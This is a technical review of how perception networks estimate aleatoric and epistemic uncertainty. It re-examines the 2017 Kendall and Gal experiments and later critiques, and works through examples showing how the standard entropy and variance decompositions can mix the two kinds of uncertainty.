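# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in perception networks: why the two are hard to separate

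## What the two kinds of uncertainty mean and how a network estimates them

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image or a laser scan, into a description of which objects are in a scene, where they are and how far away. Driver-assistance systems, robots and software for reading medical scans use these networks. Their outputs are sometimes wrong, so engineers often add a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. Splitting this measure in two has become common since 2017. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. People take a high aleatoric number as a sign of a poor sensor reading or an ambiguous scene, and a high epistemic number as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. Researchers have since tested this interpretation many times,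 with mixed results.

An object detector is a network that draws a box around each road user and assigns it a class. In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) ask for each box to come with a probability for every class and a confidence interval for its position. Both the class and the position could be uncertain for a pedestrian who stands half hidden behind a parked car at dusk. The car covers the pedestrian's legs, so the bottom edge of the box has to be guessed. The image is grainy in the low light, and the dark shape above the bonnet could be a person or a street sign. More training would not help much, because the information is missing from the image.

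Another possible problem is that the training set had hardly any pedestrians at dusk, or no images of the type of cart this pedestrian is pushing. In that case, the picture may be good enough, and a better-trained network would get it right. Feng and colleagues give road examples of both problems. A distant object that returns only a few laser points, or a camera used at night, should produce high aleatoric uncertainty. An object missing from the training data should produce high epistemic uncertainty. One possible example is the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe.

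Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word, whereas no further information will settle the toss.

The input $x$ is the image, and the label $y$ is the class or the distance. Among all the scenes that would produce exactly this image, the shape behind the car is a person in some and a sign in others. The proportions of each label across these scenes form a probability distribution, $p(y \mid x)$, which is the true relation between input and label. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about $y$ that would remain even if we knew $p(y \mid x)$ perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing $p(y \mid x)$, and more or better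 training data could reduce it.

Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what $x$ contains. If the car also had a thermal camera, the person and the sign would look quite different, which would remove uncertainty that no amount of data from the original sensors could. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap on one measured feature but separate when a second is added. With the second feature, the relation is harder to learn and needs more data. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on context, and others have since used this point to argue against the division itself.

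Neither kind of uncertainty can be observed directly, so a network outputs a number meant to track each one. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) uses capital letters for the true uncertainties and small letters for their estimates, here called the *aleatoric estimate* and the *epistemic estimate*. An estimate can be wrong. For example, the aleatoric estimate can be high where the aleatoric uncertainty is low. *Entanglement* is the particular failure in which an estimate of one kind responds to a change in the other kind.

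### The common assumption as two claims

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to popularize this interpretation of the two numbers, supporting it with experiments on road scenes and depth estimation. Kendall and Gal argued that epistemic uncertainty grows on inputs from outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not, so safety-critical systems need the epistemic part to detect situations the network has never encountered. When applied to the estimates, this common assumption amounts to two claims that experiments can test.

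Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a network and the data it receives in use. The *shift claim* is that epistemic estimates rise under dataset shift and aleatoric estimates do not. The *noise claim* is that aleatoric estimates vary with sensor noise and ambiguity in the scene, and epistemic estimates do not.

The "do not" in each claim is an important part of it. De Jong and colleagues point out that the plain sum of the two estimates would rise with unfamiliar inputs and with noisy ones, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. A test that checks only whether each estimate rises when it should will therefore pass a method that does not distinguish between them.

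The shift claim also does not simply follow from the definitions. The usual theory assumes that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that when the two may differ strongly, assessing uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. In their example, someone may swap a coin for another between tosses, so a confidence interval for the old coin's bias gives little information about the new one. An epistemic estimate could therefore be sound on familiar data and still fail to flag unfamiliar data.

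The assumption is still common. *UECP* (2026), which studies vehicles that pool their sensor evidence, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to sensor noise, measurement error and a variable environment, and epistemic uncertainty to limited data or gaps in coverage. *VoxSAOR* (2026), which predicts which parts of the space around a vehicle are occupied, distinguishes limited model knowledge from ambiguity in the observation.

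### Where the samples come from

An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each class, but this isn't enough to measure uncertainty, partly because the probability can be badly wrong away from the training data. The last step in most classifiers is the softmax, a function that turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a case in which the softmax assigns probability 1 to a class at a point far from anything in the training set.

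The other reason would apply even to a perfect probability. If you know that a coin is fair, the chance of heads is one half. If you know nothing about the coin, so that every bias is equally likely, the chance of heads averaged over the possible biases is also one half. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, averaging removes the difference between knowing the odds and not knowing them. Recovering that difference requires looking at the separate predictions before they are averaged.

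Most methods therefore produce several predictions, or samples, for the same input. In Bayesian terms, the samples represent the posterior, the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size, so the samples come from an approximation.

An *ensemble* is one such substitute. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks of the same design on the same data, five by default. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the training examples. In their tests, giving each network its own random resample of the data made performance worse. The idea is that the training data force the networks to agree where examples are plentiful and leave them free to differ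 where examples are scarce, so their disagreement serves as the epistemic estimate.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets its samples from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which keeps the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and take the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. They justify this by proving that dropout training is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. The method needs no retraining if the network already has dropout, which largely explains its popularity.

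Both methods take extra computing time. Five networks need five times the computation of one, in both training and use. Feng and colleagues put the usual number of dropout runs at 10 to 50 and judge that too slow for real-time critical systems. Kendall and Gal report that one of their networks needed 150 milliseconds per image and that 50 dropout runs often made such a network 50 times slower. At that rate, each image would take 7.5 seconds.

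Ensembles and dropout also differ in the quality of their samples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys comparisons of the methods and treats ensembles as the benchmark for the others. The networks in an ensemble start from different weights and end up at quite different solutions, whereas dropout only varies one solution slightly. Dropout therefore tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

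### The regression formulas

In a regression task the network predicts a quantity, for instance the distance to the pedestrian in metres. A standard network outputs one number, $\mu(x)$. To get an aleatoric estimate, engineers add a *variance head*, an extra output $\sigma^2(x)$ for the expected squared error of the prediction. Training minimises this loss for each example:

$$
L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)
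$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, leaving out a constant. A large $\sigma^2$ shrinks the first term, which reduces the penalty for a large error. But it also increases the logarithm, which discourages the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that, for a group of similar inputs that share one variance, the best value is their average squared error.

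Kendall and Gal point out that the uncertainty needs no labels of its own, since the variance head learns from the same distances as the main prediction. They add that examples with a high predicted variance count for less in training, so a few wrong labels do less damage. Their network outputs $\log \sigma^2$ rather than $\sigma^2$, which avoids division by zero.

Now combine the variance head with samples. Let $M$ be the number of ensemble members or dropout runs, with predictions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_M$, average prediction $\bar\mu$, and predicted variances $\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_M^2$. The total variance is then

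$$
\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}
$$

The total variance is the mean of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. If every member puts the pedestrian at about the same distance but predicts a wide variance, nearly all the uncertainty is in the aleatoric term. If the members predict very different distances, each with a narrow variance, nearly all of it is in the epistemic term. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derive this rule from the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. The identity guarantees that the two terms add up to the total variance, but not that each term measures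 the kind of uncertainty it is named for.

### The classification formulas

For classes there is no squared error to predict, and the usual measure of spread is entropy. For a set of class probabilities $p$ it is

$$
H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c
$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from member $m$, and $\bar p$ their average. The *entropy decomposition* is

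$$
\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}
$$

The remainder $I$ is the *mutual information* between the label and the network's weights, which is how much learning the label is expected to tell us about the right weights. When all members divide their probability the same way between "pedestrian" and "sign", the average has the same entropy as each member, so $I$ is zero. When some members give nearly all their probability to "pedestrian" and others to "sign", each member has low entropy but the average does not, so $I$ is large.

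Depeweg and colleagues set out this decomposition alongside the variance rule. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe it as standard, but caution that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The split is still attractive because the entropy of the averaged prediction can be equally high for a familiar but ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) uses an epistemic estimate instead of total entropy to find unfamiliar objects in laser scans.

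An alternative method adapts the variance head to classification. Kendall and Gal have the network output a mean and a variance for each *logit*, the raw class score that goes into the softmax. They draw Gaussian noise with that variance, add it to the means, and pass the result through the softmax. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the results gives the class probabilities, and training raises the probability of the correct class. The repetition adds little computation because the network runs only once, and only the noise draw and softmax are repeated.

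With several ensemble members or dropout runs, logit noise yields separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. In the method de Jong and colleagues describe, the aleatoric variance is the average of the predicted logit variances, and the epistemic variance is the variance of the predicted logit means. The method passes each variance separately through the noise-and-softmax step and uses the entropy of the resulting probabilities as the estimate. Unlike the entropy decomposition, it does not subtract one estimate from a total to get the other.

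### What people want the split for

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede to critics of the distinction that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a system must make a prediction immediately. The distinction becomes useful when the system has other options, such as refusing to answer, waiting, or collecting more data, because the right choice depends on why it is uncertain.

de Jong and colleagues compare an unfamiliar object in plain view with an object that the picture does not show. The unfamiliar object calls for a human or a better model, either of which may recognise it. A human looking at the other picture sees no more than the network did, so the remedy is a new picture. For the pedestrian behind the car, that could mean slowing down until the view clears or relying on another sensor. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor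 Degradation* (2026) builds this into the network, with predicted variance guiding how it combines the sensors when one of them has degraded. An entangled estimate would send some of these cases to the wrong remedy: a blurred image to a human who can't help, or a strange vehicle to a camera that will only photograph it again.

Epistemic estimates also help to choose which images to label, a procedure known as active learning. Human labelling is expensive, and a network learns little from a badly blurred image. Depeweg and colleagues show that the mutual information equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from one more label, so the input with the highest mutual information is the most informative one to label next.

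They tested this on three small problems, adding data over 150 rounds and selecting it by either mutual information or total entropy. They scored each method by the log-likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better. On a curve whose noise varied from place to place, mutual information reached -1.79 and total entropy -1.92. On a simulated system with abrupt random jumps, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57, and on the third problem there was almost no difference. These results are evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can improve data selection, but the networks had only two layers of 20 units and inputs of a few dimensions. Even in these small networks, the quality of the separation depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting came close to the best available reference method, while others did not.

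One test of an uncertainty estimate on images is *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like them. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the estimate ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input above a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Rank correlation* measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items, on a scale from -1 to 1. Researchers use it to compare an aleatoric estimate with annotator disagreement, the spread of labels that several people give the same image, and to check whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates order the images differently at all.

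## The 2017 road-scene and depth experiments behind the common assumption

Kendall and Gal based their account of the two uncertainties on tasks in which a network makes a prediction for every pixel of an image. In semantic segmentation the network predicts a class, such as road or sky, and in depth regression it predicts the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.

The 2017 experiments used three datasets, all small by current standards. CamVid has 367 training images and 233 test images of streets by day and at dusk, with 11 classes. NYUv2 has 1,449 images from 464 indoor scenes, with 40 classes and depth measurements. Make3D has 400 training images and 134 test images of outdoor scenes, with depths from a laser scanner.

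Most of the experiments used a DenseNet, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. According to Kendall and Gal's conference poster, it had 103 layers and 9.4 million parameters. Dropout followed every convolutional layer, and the epistemic estimate came from running the network 50 times on each image with dropout on. The aleatoric estimate came from an output that predicted variance for depth, and from noise added to the logits for classes.

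### Small gains in accuracy and some telling pictures

Kendall and Gal first compared a plain network with versions that modelled one type of uncertainty or both. They scored segmentation by the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, where 100 is perfect. On CamVid, the plain network scored 67.1. Modelling epistemic uncertainty raised this to 67.2, aleatoric uncertainty to 67.4, and both to 67.5. On the indoor scenes, with a different base network, the scores were 36.5, 36.7, 37.1 and 37.3, in the same order.

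In both cases the two gains add up, as one would expect if the two parts dealt with different problems. But the gains are a few tenths of a point, and the tables give one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs. The gains also don't add up for depth on Make3D, where the aleatoric part alone cut the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 and adding the epistemic part did not reduce it further.

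The uncertainty maps are more persuasive. The aleatoric estimate was high at object edges, on reflective surfaces and far from the camera. The epistemic estimate was high on people, who were rare in the indoor training images. In one street scene the network failed to segment a footpath, and the epistemic estimate rose there but the aleatoric estimate did not.

Even in these maps, the separation is incomplete. Make3D has no depth labels beyond 70 metres, and Kendall and Gal note that such distances dominate the epistemic map. Distant points also have high aleatoric estimates, so a faraway object in this dataset can raise both estimates. The maps are also Kendall and Gal's main evidence for their claim about noise, because their measured comparisons varied the training and test data but not the noise.

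### What happened with less training data

For those comparisons, Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, half or all of a dataset, then averaged each estimate over every pixel in a test set. They also tested some of the networks on NYUv2, which none of them had trained on. These are the depth results:

| Training data | Test data | Error (root mean square) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
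|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

For segmentation, they measured the aleatoric estimate as an entropy and the epistemic estimate as the variance of the logits:

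| Training data | Test data | Overlap score | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic logit variance (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | not given | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | not given | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The first three depth rows are the best evidence for the common assumption. With four times as much training data, the epistemic variance fell by 64%, while the aleatoric variance stayed within a narrow range. Both variances would have fallen if they measured the same thing.

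The Make3D results fit less well with another of Kendall and Gal's conclusions, that large datasets mostly explain away epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal counted CamVid as large, and it has about 400 training images. With all 400 Make3D images, the epistemic variance was still almost six times the aleatoric variance.

The segmentation rows are weaker evidence. The epistemic estimate fell by 31% as the training data increased from a quarter of the dataset to all of it. The aleatoric estimate, which Kendall and Gal describe as relatively constant, was over 40% higher with half the data than with a quarter or all of it. The difference follows no trend, so it may be chance variation between training runs. But if chance can move one estimate by 40%, a 31% fall in the other is not strong evidence, even though that estimate fell each time the amount of data increased.

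### What happened on a different dataset

Running a street-scene network on indoor images directly tests the shift claim. The epistemic estimate rose, as the claim predicts. For the network trained on all of CamVid, it increased almost ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8.

However, the aleatoric estimate also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264. The network trained on a quarter of the data showed nearly the same increase, from 0.106 to 0.247. Kendall and Gal write that aleatoric uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples", although it more than doubles in their own segmentation results.

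The ninefold rise in the epistemic estimate and the 2.4-fold rise in the aleatoric estimate are not directly comparable, because the two columns use different measures. Entropy over 11 classes cannot exceed about 2.4, whereas a variance has no upper limit.

A better reply is that indoor scenes may be more ambiguous than street scenes. Kendall and Gal say that indoor scenes have much less structure. In that case a higher aleatoric estimate would be correct, but the experiment would have changed ambiguity and familiarity at the same time, so it can't show that the aleatoric estimate is unaffected by unfamiliar data. A network with 11 street classes also has no correct label for a sofa, so there is no true distribution over its labels to compare the estimate with.

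The depth results fit the claim better. When the Make3D networks were tested on indoor images, the epistemic variance rose by 75% for the network trained on all the data and by 94% for the one trained on a quarter of it. The aleatoric variance fell slightly in one case and by 23% in the other. Here too, the images were not only unfamiliar but also showed much shorter distances, since rooms are smaller than outdoor scenes. The aleatoric estimate tends to be lower at short distances, which could have hidden an increase caused by unfamiliar data.

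Adding training data also affected the two tasks differently. Kendall and Gal conclude that enough data can eliminate epistemic uncertainty, except on inputs from outside the training distribution. The segmentation results are consistent with this. On NYUv2, which contains indoor scenes, the epistemic estimate was 10.9 with a quarter of CamVid and 11.8 with all of it. For depth, the estimate on NYUv2 fell from 15.0 to 4.87, even though the extra training images were all outdoor scenes.

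The uncertainty may have fallen because the extra outdoor images helped the network learn something about depth that also holds indoors. Or the dropout runs may have come to agree with each other while remaining wrong, in which case the lower uncertainty would hide errors that were still there. The missing error figures for NYUv2 would have helped to decide between these explanations.

The depth results also show why an alarm threshold can't be carried over from one network to another. The network trained on all of Make3D had an epistemic variance of 4.87 on indoor images, which were unlike anything in its training data. The network trained on a quarter of Make3D had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on ordinary Make3D test images. A threshold of 6 would miss the unfamiliar images given to the first network and flag the familiar ones given to the second.

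### Averages over whole datasets

All of these figures are averages over all the pixels in a test set, so they are limited evidence of how well a warning system would work. A car has to decide about one object in one image. If a strange vehicle covers 1% of the pixels and the epistemic estimate there is ten times its usual value, the average for the image goes up by only 9%. A clear difference between two averages also doesn't show how often a single familiar image would score higher than a single unfamiliar one. An AUROC would show that.

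The shift from streets to kitchens is also extreme. In use, a car will meet fog, a new city or an unusual vehicle, and most of the image will still look like a road. An uncertainty estimate that distinguishes streets from kitchens may or may not respond to these smaller changes.

*Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI*, Kendall's blog post about the work, made the result look cleaner than it was. It presented four of the five depth rows, labelled "dataset #1" and "dataset #2", and left out the segmentation rows in which the aleatoric estimate more than doubled. Kendall attributed the steady aleatoric variance to testing on the same problem with the same sensor. But the Make3D data come from a laser scanner and the NYUv2 data from a colour-and-depth camera.

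The explanation also narrows the claim. If the aleatoric estimate stays constant because the sensor is the same, it should change when the sensor does. Kendall and Gal's poster says that greater sensor precision can explain away aleatoric uncertainty. Putting a new camera on a car causes a dataset shift and also changes the noise, so on this view the aleatoric estimate should respond to some shifts.

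### When each estimate stands in for the other

Another result in the same paper points towards entanglement. Kendall and Gal tested networks that each modelled only one of the two uncertainties, and found that the remaining predictions became more accurate as they removed the most uncertain pixels. Both estimates were therefore useful for finding errors, but their accuracy curves were very similar.

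Kendall and Gal took the similar curves to mean that the two estimates rank pixels similarly. They suggested that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate tends to compensate for the missing one. This explanation is plausible, but similar curves do not prove similar rankings, because discarding different pixels could leave the same accuracy. A rank correlation between the two estimates would have shown whether the rankings were similar.

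This compensation is a problem for anyone who uses only one of the estimates. If a variance head on its own also picks up errors caused by too little training data, users cannot attribute a high value to the sensor or the scene. Kendall and Gal's remark leaves open whether the compensation stops once a network models both. Their depth table is harder to interpret on this point because its two columns of depth estimates may come from separate networks. The error of 3.87 for the full dataset is the one they report elsewhere for the network with the epistemic part alone, while the network with both parts had an error of 4.08.

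### How the assumption spread through driving research

The assumption reached autonomous driving in the same year, partly through the same people. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), by McAllister, Gal, Kendall and colleagues, describes epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity", meaning how close a new situation is to earlier ones. Its examples of aleatoric uncertainty are an over-exposed image and a featureless wall. The paper proposes passing such uncertainties from perception to the parts of the system that predict and decide.

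Later authors added road examples. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with raindrops and sun glare, and epistemic uncertainty with a snowy road and a rickshaw. Some of these examples can involve both kinds. Raindrops on the lens would also cause epistemic uncertainty in a network trained only in dry weather, and falling snow not only changes the look of the road but can also cause aleatoric uncertainty by obscuring a sensor. Corbière acknowledges that the distinction depends on context.

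Most detectors in this period did not estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Of the 21 detectors with uncertainty estimates listed in a 2020 review by Feng and colleagues, 14 modelled only the aleatoric kind, three only the epistemic kind, and four both. Speed was one reason to leave out the epistemic kind. In *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving*, Meyer and Thakurdesai (2019) credit the division to Kendall and Gal, and judge methods that need repeated runs unsuitable for real-time driving. They model only aleatoric uncertainty, on the grounds that a larger dataset cannot reduce it. Kendall and Gal suspected that when only one kind is modelled, its estimate stands in for the other.

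Later papers disagree about the assumption. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) calls aleatoric uncertainty the more suitable measure for detecting shift in corrupted images, because it reflects uncertainty within the data. This is the opposite of the shift claim, although the definition is much the same. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (August 2026) still describes the epistemic part as a possible signal of model uncertainty under shift.

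Feng and colleagues write that four earlier studies "verify" the usual reading of the two uncertainties. Their own experiments support this less than one might expect. They trained versions of one camera-based detector on about 70,000 frames from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on that dataset and two others, KITTI and Lyft. On Lyft, the plain detector's average precision (a standard accuracy score out of 100) for cars and people dropped from 40.6 to 5.3.

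Feng and colleagues found no substantial improvement from ensembles over a single network with a variance head, and adding dropout made the uncertainty scores worse. If a system needs epistemic estimates on unfamiliar data, the versions that included them should have had an advantage there. The ensembles ran at three to six frames per second and the dropout versions at two to three, compared with 15 for the variance head alone. Feng and colleagues concluded that the gain did not justify the loss of speed.

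Feng and colleagues explain the ensemble result with Kendall and Gal's argument that large training sets remove epistemic uncertainty. This could account for the scores on BDD100K but not on Lyft, because Kendall and Gal made an exception for data unlike the training set. The result doesn't refute the claim that epistemic uncertainty rises on such data. The scores rate the combined prediction, so we can't tell from them whether the epistemic estimate rose on Lyft. When scoring box positions, Feng and colleagues also counted only detections that closely matched a real object, which leaves out many of the failures that an epistemic warning is supposed to catch.

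## How the standard formulas mix the two

Small datasets and crude dropout samples may explain some of the overlap in Kendall and Gal's results. But the formulas themselves can also mix the two estimates, even when the network's code is correct, as a few small calculations show.

### Two networks and one dark shape

Suppose a two-member ensemble is used to classify the dark shape behind the parked car as a pedestrian or a sign. The table applies the entropy decomposition to several pairs of predictions. Entropies are in bits, so with two classes the total cannot exceed 1.

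| Probability of "pedestrian", member A | Member B | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.469 | 0.361 | 0.108 |

When members predict 0.9 and 0.1, they disagree, so the epistemic estimate is correctly high. The aleatoric estimate is 0.469 because each member gives a 10% chance to the class it considers less likely. If such images always show a pedestrian, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and all of the 0.469 comes from incomplete learning.

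When both members output 0.5, the decomposition counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. That is correct if half of the scenes that produce this image contain a pedestrian. But the members would also output 0.5 if neither had learned anything about such shapes and both defaulted to even odds. The decomposition uses only the members' probabilities, so it cannot distinguish randomness in the scenes from ignorance that all the members share.

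Young (2026) measured a case of this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin flip decides whether the probability of "yes" is 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data contain no information about the flip. Anyone who knew the flip would still have 0.469 bits of uncertainty, out of 1 bit without it, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.531 bits, the same as for the members at 0.9 and 0.1. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, and every network learned to answer 0.5. Their disagreement therefore fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005 after 3,000 times as much training, while the epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.531 bits.

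Young's networks learned from many versions of the problem, whereas a road detector learns from one fixed dataset. Young analysed the fixed-dataset case using linear models with more weights than training examples. How much these models disagree on a new input depends on the scale of their random starting weights, and doubling that scale quadruples the variance between them even when the data stay the same. Detectors are not linear, so this result shows a possible problem but not its size in practice.

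Extra training data can also lower the aleatoric estimate when only epistemic uncertainty has fallen. Suppose that a certain shape is always a pedestrian, and that both members assign a probability of 0.7 to "pedestrian" at first and 0.99 after training on more data. The aleatoric estimate falls from 0.881 to 0.081, while the epistemic estimate stays at zero.

Noise can affect the epistemic estimate in a similar way. If a blur moves the members' predictions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the epistemic estimate drops from 0.531 to 0.119. The two estimates add up to at most 1 bit, so when the aleatoric estimate is high, the epistemic estimate must be low. A strange vehicle could therefore produce a lower epistemic estimate in fog than on a clear day.

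The last two rows of the table have the same gap of 0.2 between the members, but the epistemic estimate is almost four times as high at 0.8 and 1.0 as at 0.4 and 0.6. An approximation in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) helps to explain this:

$$
I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{\bar p_c}
$$

The variance between the members is 0.01 in both rows. But at 0.8 and 1.0, the average probability of "sign" is only 0.1, and dividing by such a small number gives a large result. Converted to bits, the approximation gives 0.029 and 0.080. The value for the second pair is too low, but it is correctly higher than for the first. The higher figure is defensible, since one member's probability implies a sign in one of every five images of this kind and the other's implies none. Still, with an alarm threshold on this estimate, less disagreement is needed to trigger the alarm when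 the prediction is confident than when it is uncertain.

### Which properties should the measures have?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) made a general argument from such oddities. They listed properties that any measure of the two uncertainties should have and checked the entropy decomposition against them. They considered a whole distribution over the possible probabilities of a class instead of two members.

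Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, which people often represent by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The decomposition then gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimate reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability that the shape is a pedestrian rather than a sign is either 0 or 1, with both equally likely. Someone in that position is not completely ignorant, because they have ruled out every probability in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

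A good reply is that if every bias of a coin really is equally likely, a person who learned the exact bias would still face 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average, so learning could remove only 0.28. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that a uniform distribution represents a person who knows that all biases are equally common in the same way as a person who knows nothing at all. The second person can say only that the true aleatoric uncertainty lies between 0 and 1 bit. The disagreement is therefore about whether a probability distribution can represent ignorance, and Wimmer and colleagues suspect that it can't. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run, and that the error can be large.

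Epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same when a range of possible probabilities shifts without changing width. Under the entropy decomposition, it changes from 0.039 bits for the range 0.3 to 0.7, to 0.043 for 0.45 to 0.85, and to 0.068 for 0.6 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 for the range 0.45 to 0.85, which is too high, but the estimate does change as the range shifts.

They seem to be wrong that mutual information can fail to rise when the possible probabilities spread out around the same average. Spreading them out leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the average entropy of the individual hypotheses, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, has to rise. Their example compares two distributions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, and even there mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

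Their objection to adding the two parts matters more for perception. Before training, the total and the epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If these are on the same scale and the total is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts, the aleatoric part has to be zero, even for a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the total minus the epistemic part can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The average entropy that people report is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

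Further experiments on small photographs (CIFAR10) and handwritten digits (MNIST) used ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which draws samples from a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network. As the training set grew from 1% of the data to all of it, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, as it did for the members that went from 0.7 to 0.99.

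In another test, Wimmer and colleagues reduced the resolution of the images. The aleatoric estimate generally rose, while the epistemic estimate mostly stayed low and flat, even at three by three pixels. They find this suspicious because they expected a harder task to leave more epistemic uncertainty. But the noise claim also predicts this result, so the result is weak evidence against the usual reading.

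Finally, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on random polygons. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose with the ensemble, but nearly all of the increase was epistemic with the Laplace approximation. The split for the same unfamiliar images can therefore depend on how the samples were drawn.

### What defenders of the measures answer

The usual reading still appears in recent work. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (October 2026) describes entropy measures as popular and states that more data will not help when uncertainty is mainly aleatoric. More careful defenders of this reading give up part of it.

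Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, start from the cross-entropy between the predicting model and the true model. Because the true model is unknown, they treat the entropy decomposition as one of several approximations to this cross-entropy. In their account, aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the predicting model, not of the data. They agree with Wimmer and colleagues that the average entropy is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

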